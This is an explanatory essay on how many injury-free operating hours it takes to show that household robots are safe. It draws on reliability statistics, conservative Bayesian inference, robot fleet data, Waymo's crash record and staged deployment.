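The 5,000 robots work about 5.5 million hours a year. A year without a serious injury puts the rate of serious injuries below about 5.5 in 10 million hours. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10 million hours takes 30 million hours without a serious injury, or about five and a half years, and each injury during that time increases the hours required.

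| Serious injuries so far | 95% upper limit on the rate | Hours needed to show 1 in 10 million | Years for 5,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / T | 30 million | 5.5 |
| 1 | 4.7 / T | 47 million | 8.7 |
| 2 | 6.3 / T | 63 million | 11.5 |
| 3 | 7.8 / T | 78 million | 14.2 |

Whether one serious injury per 10 million operating hours is good enough depends partly on how many robots the company goes on to sell. A million robots would work about 1.1 billion hours a year and, at that rate, seriously injure about 110 people.

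The test would also fail many robots that are safer than required. A robot with half the permitted rate of serious injuries has only a 22% chance of completing 30 million hours without one. A robot with a tenth of the permitted rate would still seriously injure somebody in about a quarter of such trials.

### From aircraft software to driverless cars

Engineers faced this problem long before household robots. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions, or once every 10 billion hours on average. Testing one copy would take an average of 1.1 million years to produce a failure, and testing 10,000 copies would still take 114 years. Butler and Finelli added that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies.

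Operating hours can more easily show that a household robot is safe enough, because its maker wants to sell thousands of copies and a limit of one failure in 10 million hours is a thousand times less strict. But Butler and Finelli's "ultrareliable" range begins at exactly that limit.

They also checked whether engineers could save time by fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement. In one program, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% to 0.08% as engineers removed the first few bugs. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last one would take about 340,000 years to cause a failure.

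Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should expect next. If the observer knew nothing about a program beforehand, and it has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run perfectly for 1,000 hours therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. By the same formula, after a year without a serious injury, the 5,000 robots have only an even chance of a second. If the fleet were ten times as large in the second year, the chance would be 9%.

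Kalra and Paddock, of the US research institute RAND, applied the classical version of the calculation to cars in 2016. Smith (2018), in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, quotes their best-known result. A company would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that driverless cars cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which is roughly the rate for American drivers. The 275 million again comes from the rule of three, as 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

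### What the maker knew beforehand

A maker always knows more about its robot than these calculations assume, because it has run tests and analysed hazards, and it may have limited the robot's force. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with operating hours, but an assessor normally has to assign a probability to every possible injury rate before the first robot ships. Nobody can do that with much confidence, and a convenient guess may determine the result.

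Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) requires the assessor to state only one or two prior beliefs, such as "I am 90% sure that the rate is below 1 in 100 million hours". The assessor then uses the least favourable set of probabilities that agrees with them. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applied the method to driverless cars and found that an assessor could derive useful claims even from limited prior knowledge.

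In a simple case, the assessor is initially confident, with probability θ, that the rate is no higher than a design goal ε. The maker wants to show that the rate is below a less demanding limit p. The least favourable assumption is that if the robot misses its goal, it is only just worse than p, since a robot like that is the most likely to get through a trial unnoticed. After T hours without a serious injury, the assessor's confidence that the robot meets the limit is at least:

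θe^(−εT) / (θe^(−εT) + (1 − θ)e^(−pT))

The table shows how long the 5,000 robots would need to operate to reach 95% confidence in a limit of 1 in 10 million hours, if their design goal was 1 in 100 million hours.

| Initial confidence in the design goal | Injury-free hours needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33 million | 6.0 |
| 80% | 17 million | 3.2 |
| 90% | 8.3 million | 1.5 |

An assessor who starts out 50% sure does no better than with the rule of three. One who starts out 90% sure saves four years, but only because of that initial confidence, which has to rest on scenario tests, hazard analyses and engineering judgement. The result therefore still depends on test coverage, since 90% confidence isn't justified if the tests missed the tangled lamp cord.

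*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) acknowledges that the other evidence has to support very strong beliefs. It partly addresses this by proposing additional safety subsystems that don't rely on machine learning, so that engineers can verify them by conventional methods. A fixed force limit on a household robot would be a good example, although it wouldn't justify confidence that the robot won't scald someone.

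There are also general reasons to distrust high initial confidence. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) told fellow specialists that expensive analyses used to show that accidents are very unlikely are often wrong. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher from the 2020 study argues that asking what driving adds to an earlier claim is still more realistic than pretending to know nothing about the car. The same researcher complains that people still claim great safety on seriously inadequate evidence.

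### Five thousand homes

The rule of three treats every hour alike, but extra hours in one kitchen, like extra test trials there, provide little information about other kitchens. The maker should therefore apply the rule to homes as well as hours. If none of the 5,000 homes contains a particular hazard, it could still be present in up to 3/5,000 (0.06%) of all homes, or 600 in a million, however long each robot runs. After five and a half injury-free years, the calculation by hours would give an upper limit of about 110 serious injuries a year among a million robots. But data from the same 5,000 homes couldn't rule out that, in 600 of a million homes, the robot would hurt somebody in its first week.

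A fleet of this size is still much better than a test programme at finding moderately rare hazards. If one kitchen in 200 has a hob with loose knobs, about 25 of the 5,000 homes will have one. But if a fixture is found in only one home in 10,000, there is a 61% chance that none of the 5,000 homes has it, even though about a hundred homes in a million would.

The maker could collect its 30 million hours from 50,000 homes in 200 days instead. That would lower the limit for an unseen hazard from 600 homes in a million to 60. But 200 days leaves little time for robots' joints to wear out, or for babies who couldn't move at the start to become fast crawlers.

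*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends CBI to tests whose results may depend on one another. It finds that failures can allow an assessor's confidence to grow towards certainty. A few scattered failures suggest that the tests differed, whereas an unbroken run of successes might amount to one success repeated many times.

### Ninety-six robots with one job

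Robots of the same design may not behave alike. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a working day when 96 two-armed AgiBot G2 robots packed phones, chargers and manuals into boxes. They completed 9,834 attempts in 660 robot-hours. People reset the workstations, watched for safety problems and recorded whether each attempt had succeeded.

The researchers logged 30 faults on 22 of the robots, or one for every 22 robot-hours. At that rate, a household robot running three hours a day would have a fault about once a week. Computers or networks caused 19 of the faults, hardware caused nine, and in the other two cases the robot wasn't ready to start. Most faults only interrupted operation, but an interruption could be dangerous in a home, for example if a robot lost its connection while holding a pan.

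Individual robots completed between 45 and 222 attempts. Every robot had the same task, but robots 3 and 4 succeeded in most of their attempts, while robots 6 and 7 failed in most of theirs. According to the study, robots of the same model can differ in hardware and calibration. The policy also changed during the day, and a failure could end an attempt early, which would let an unsuccessful robot make more attempts.

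The faults weren't independent. When a shared computer ran out of memory, four neighbouring robots stopped within two minutes of each other. The nine hardware faults occurred on only six robots. There was about a 1 in 400 chance of random faults affecting so few robots, so some robots were probably more fault-prone or hadn't recovered properly from their first fault. A fleet-wide average can hide a few bad machines, and the people who live with those machines face a much higher risk than average.

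Even if nobody had been hurt, 660 hours would only show that serious injuries happen less than once every 220 hours.

### A robot that changes every fortnight

The rule of three also assumes that the robot stays the same. Suppose the company updates the robot policy every two weeks. The 5,000 robots work 210,000 hours between updates, so two weeks without a serious injury only bounds the current version's serious-injury rate at about 1.4 per 100,000 hours. To bound it at 1 per 10 million hours in the same period, the company would need about 714,000 robots.

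If the maker instead adds up the hours of all versions, it assumes that no update made the robot more dangerous. This is risky because an update can make a robot perform worse, as happened in the phone-packing research. Before the robots learned from their own attempts, the policy succeeded 79% of the time on two robots that had supplied none of the training data. Training on the experience of 96 robots raised this to 98%, but training on the experience of only eight lowered it to 71%. These figures measure task success rather than injuries, but a safety record could get worse in the same way. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to the harm a bad fix can do, and that engineers can gain confidence in a fix only by running the software for a long time afterwards.

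Updates that fix faults bring smaller improvements over time, because the most frequent faults show up first. In one military-style command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fleet of 5,000 household robots runs for a total of about 625 years each calendar year, so a fault that rare would cause an error about once every eight years in that fleet, and 25 times a year in a fleet of a million.

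Some of the evidence gathered before a change is still useful afterward. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) extends CBI to a driverless vehicle that moves to a new setting. In its example, adverse scenarios make up 14% of the old setting and 9% of the new one, and the assessor starts 80% confident in the vehicle. After 200 scenarios without a failure in the new setting, confidence is 84% if the assessor ignores the old record. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises it to 90%. Further old scenarios would hardly help, because the assessor still isn't certain that the vehicle does as well in the new setting as in the old one. Other researchers have made similar calculations for software updates, assuming that the new version is probably an improvement.

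### Early buyers and missing reports

The first people to buy a $20,000 robot will probably differ from later customers. Suppose the robot seriously injures someone once in 10 million hours in most homes, but twenty times as often in homes where somebody is unsteady on their feet. If such homes make up 2% of early sales and 20% of later ones, the average injury rate will rise about three and a half times even if the robot doesn't change.

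The tasks owners request can also change. If cooking takes up 1% of the hours in the first year, the 5.5 million hours include only 55,000 hours of cooking. A year without injuries would then put an upper bound of about 5.5 per 100,000 hours on the injury rate for cooking, a hundred times the bound for the whole fleet. The maker should be cautious about quoting the fleet's figure once owners start asking for cooking more often.

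The maker also has to find out about the injuries. If only a share r of them are reported, a record with no reported injuries gives a limit of 3/(rT) instead of 3/T. With one report for every five injuries, the first-year limit would rise fivefold to 2.7 per million hours. Some victims won't know that the robot was responsible. A man who slips in the hall may not connect his fall with the robot that mopped there an hour earlier.

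### The best case so far

Waymo's robotaxis have the strongest safety record of this kind. Waymo reports that they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, and it compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
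| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The first row implies about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. The 95% interval for the three crashes runs up to nearly nine, but even nine would be about 85% fewer than 58, so chance can't explain the difference.

An independent study by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), supports the general result. It covered about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and found 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would usually report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer reportable crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where there were too few miles to conclude much.

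Waymo had several advantages that the maker of a household robot lacks. Its cars work in a bounded domain, and the comparison of their crash rates with those of human drivers leaves out motorways and includes no city with much snow. Waymo can also make that comparison because American states record crashes and estimate how many miles people drive. The baseline has to be local, because human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. A company could make its record look better by choosing the wrong city for comparison.

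Nobody has a comparable figure for injuries per hour of washing up. Hospital records and time-use surveys might give a rough one, but it would mostly cover people who hurt themselves. If a robot spares its owner a cut finger but scalds a visitor, the two injuries are not equivalent, because the visitor's was inflicted on someone else.

US regulators require robotaxi companies to report crashes but not to publish their mileage. Only Waymo publishes it, so the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) couldn't calculate a crash rate for any of Waymo's competitors. IIHS also had to remove hundreds of duplicate reports, and it judged only 22% of the remaining 736 crashes serious enough for an ordinary driver to report. It considers the current system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion of robotaxis. Home robots have no equivalent system, and nobody has settled whether a bruise or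 a near fall would count as a reportable incident.

Waymo's 271 million miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but Waymo says it still has too few miles to compare deaths with statistical confidence. The total also combines miles driven by many software versions. Waymo uses a separate set of tests and arguments to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release, then checks the crash record afterwards to see whether that process worked.

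### The hours that exist

Counterpoint Research, cited in HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*, estimates that more than 38,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first three quarters of 2026, including over 16,000 in the third. Theme parks, shops and other public venues accounted for most of the growth. But many humanoids do little work. Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimated that about 20,000 had been installed in 2025 and that only a few thousand were really working, according to Nexithon Technologies. Most of the others were for entertainment.

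Even if all 38,000 robots worked every day, an evaluator could not simply add their hours together, because they are different designs running different policies. An injury-free year for one company's robot in a shop provides almost no evidence about the safety of another company's robot in a kitchen.

Agility's stock market filing reports more than 65,000 operating hours, one of the few totals available for a single company, according to Nexithon Technologies. The imaginary fleet of 5,000 robots would work that long in less than five days. If Agility's robots had seriously injured nobody in that time, the rule of three would put their rate of serious injuries below about 1 in 22,000 hours. That limit would apply only to robots behind barriers, where they had little opportunity to hurt anyone. Nexithon adds that no company publishes the hours worked by each robot or the share of tasks that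 need human help, and an outsider would need both to judge how the total came about.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini returned to their argument and regretted how little evidence engineers had collected from years of using software in critical systems. They wanted ways to counter the commercial incentives for secrecy. Robot makers have these incentives too, since a company that publishes the injuries its robots cause may look worse than a competitor that doesn't count them.

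### Near misses

Serious injuries should be rare, so a maker can learn sooner from near misses, such as a knife that passes close to someone's face or a full pan that tilts without spilling. Runtime monitors and force sensors can record some of them. Suppose the 5,000 robots have 100 near misses in two weeks, and there is one serious injury for every 1,000 near misses. The maker could then estimate the rate of serious injuries, about 4.8 per 10 million hours, in two weeks instead of several years.

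The estimate depends on there being one injury for every 1,000 near misses, and that ratio may be wrong. If the true ratio is one in 100, the robot is ten times as dangerous as estimated. The ratio also differs between kinds of near miss, since a dropped carving knife is more likely to injure someone than a dropped plastic cup.

Waymo's results show how misleading such a ratio can be. In the human benchmark, about one injury crash in 18 was serious. Waymo had about 180 injury crashes, so an analyst who applied the human ratio would have expected about ten serious ones, but there were only three. The ratio would have overestimated the danger from Waymo's cars, and it could underestimate the danger from a household robot. A robot with soft padding might often bump into people harmlessly but occasionally leave a gas tap open, and the number of bumps wouldn't help anyone estimate that risk.

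Near misses are still very useful for finding faults. An engineer who sees a recording of a robot brushing against a gas knob can fix the problem without knowing the injury rate. Near misses can also show a fleet's operators that their list of hazards is incomplete before an accident happens.

### Releasing robots in stages

A small first release limits the damage while the maker finds out how dangerous the robot is. Suppose a robot seriously injures somebody once every 100,000 operating hours, far more often than its maker believes, and the maker takes a month after the first injury to understand what happened and stop the fleet. A fleet of 5,000 robots would injure four or five more people in that month. A fleet of 100 would probably injure nobody else, although it would take almost a year, on average, to cause the first injury.

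The maker can base the size of each deployment stage on the hours the robots have already worked. Bishop and colleagues did this for driverless vehicles with a version of CBI that they call confidence bootstrapping. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), they calculate a lower limit on the probability that the fleet will operate for a fixed future period without a failure. The company keeps the early risk small and expands deployment as safe operation raises that limit.

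A simplified example shows why this works. An assessor is 90% sure that a robot's rate of serious injuries is low enough to ignore, but has no idea what the rate is otherwise. Before release, the chance of a serious injury could be as high as 10%. If the fleet then operates for some time without one, the chance of one over the same number of hours again is at most 2.6%, however dangerous the robot is. This is because a very dangerous robot would probably have injured somebody already, and a slightly dangerous one probably won't in the next period. If the company makes the next period ten times as long as all operation so far, the limit rises to 7.3%.

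For an observer with no prior knowledge, by contrast, the chance of an injury in the next period of equal length was 50%. Gradual release therefore makes good use of prior evidence but does little to make up for a lack of it. The calculation also assumes that later homes resemble earlier ones and that the maker doesn't change the robot between stages. Most makers plan to improve the robot at every stage, so they lose some of the benefit of gradual release.

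Staging can apply to updates as well. A company with a million robots could send a new policy to 10,000 of them first. If the new version injured somebody every 10,000 operating hours, the smaller group would cause about three injuries on the first day, compared with about 300 if the whole fleet had received it.

### Who bears the risk

All these methods gather evidence from robots working around people who may get hurt. If a robot's true rate of serious injury were 1 per million hours, a fleet that worked the full 30 million hours would seriously injure about 30 people by the time the data showed that the robot had missed its target. The owner may have accepted this risk, but guests and cleaners probably haven't, and the owner's children are too young to consent to it.

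Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that when engineers can't demonstrate the required safety in advance, society can refuse to use the system or initially accept a weaker requirement. They consider this a social and political decision about acceptable risk, and argue that technical evidence shouldn't be overstated to settle it. A robot maker that presents operation in its first customers' homes as proof of safety is making that decision for those customers.

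The best argument for an early release is that people also die because of delays. Waymo cites a RAND model in which introducing driverless cars once they are slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting for much safer ones. This is persuasive for cars because human driving injures so many people. It is much less persuasive for tidying a living room, which people already do fairly safely. A moderately safe robot could still be an improvement for some people, such as a frail person who would otherwise climb on a chair to reach a cupboard.

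Frail people are the hardest to protect during a trial, so a responsible maker would start with healthy adults who understand the risks and live alone. But injury-free hours in their homes would provide little evidence that the robot is safe in homes with toddlers or frail people.
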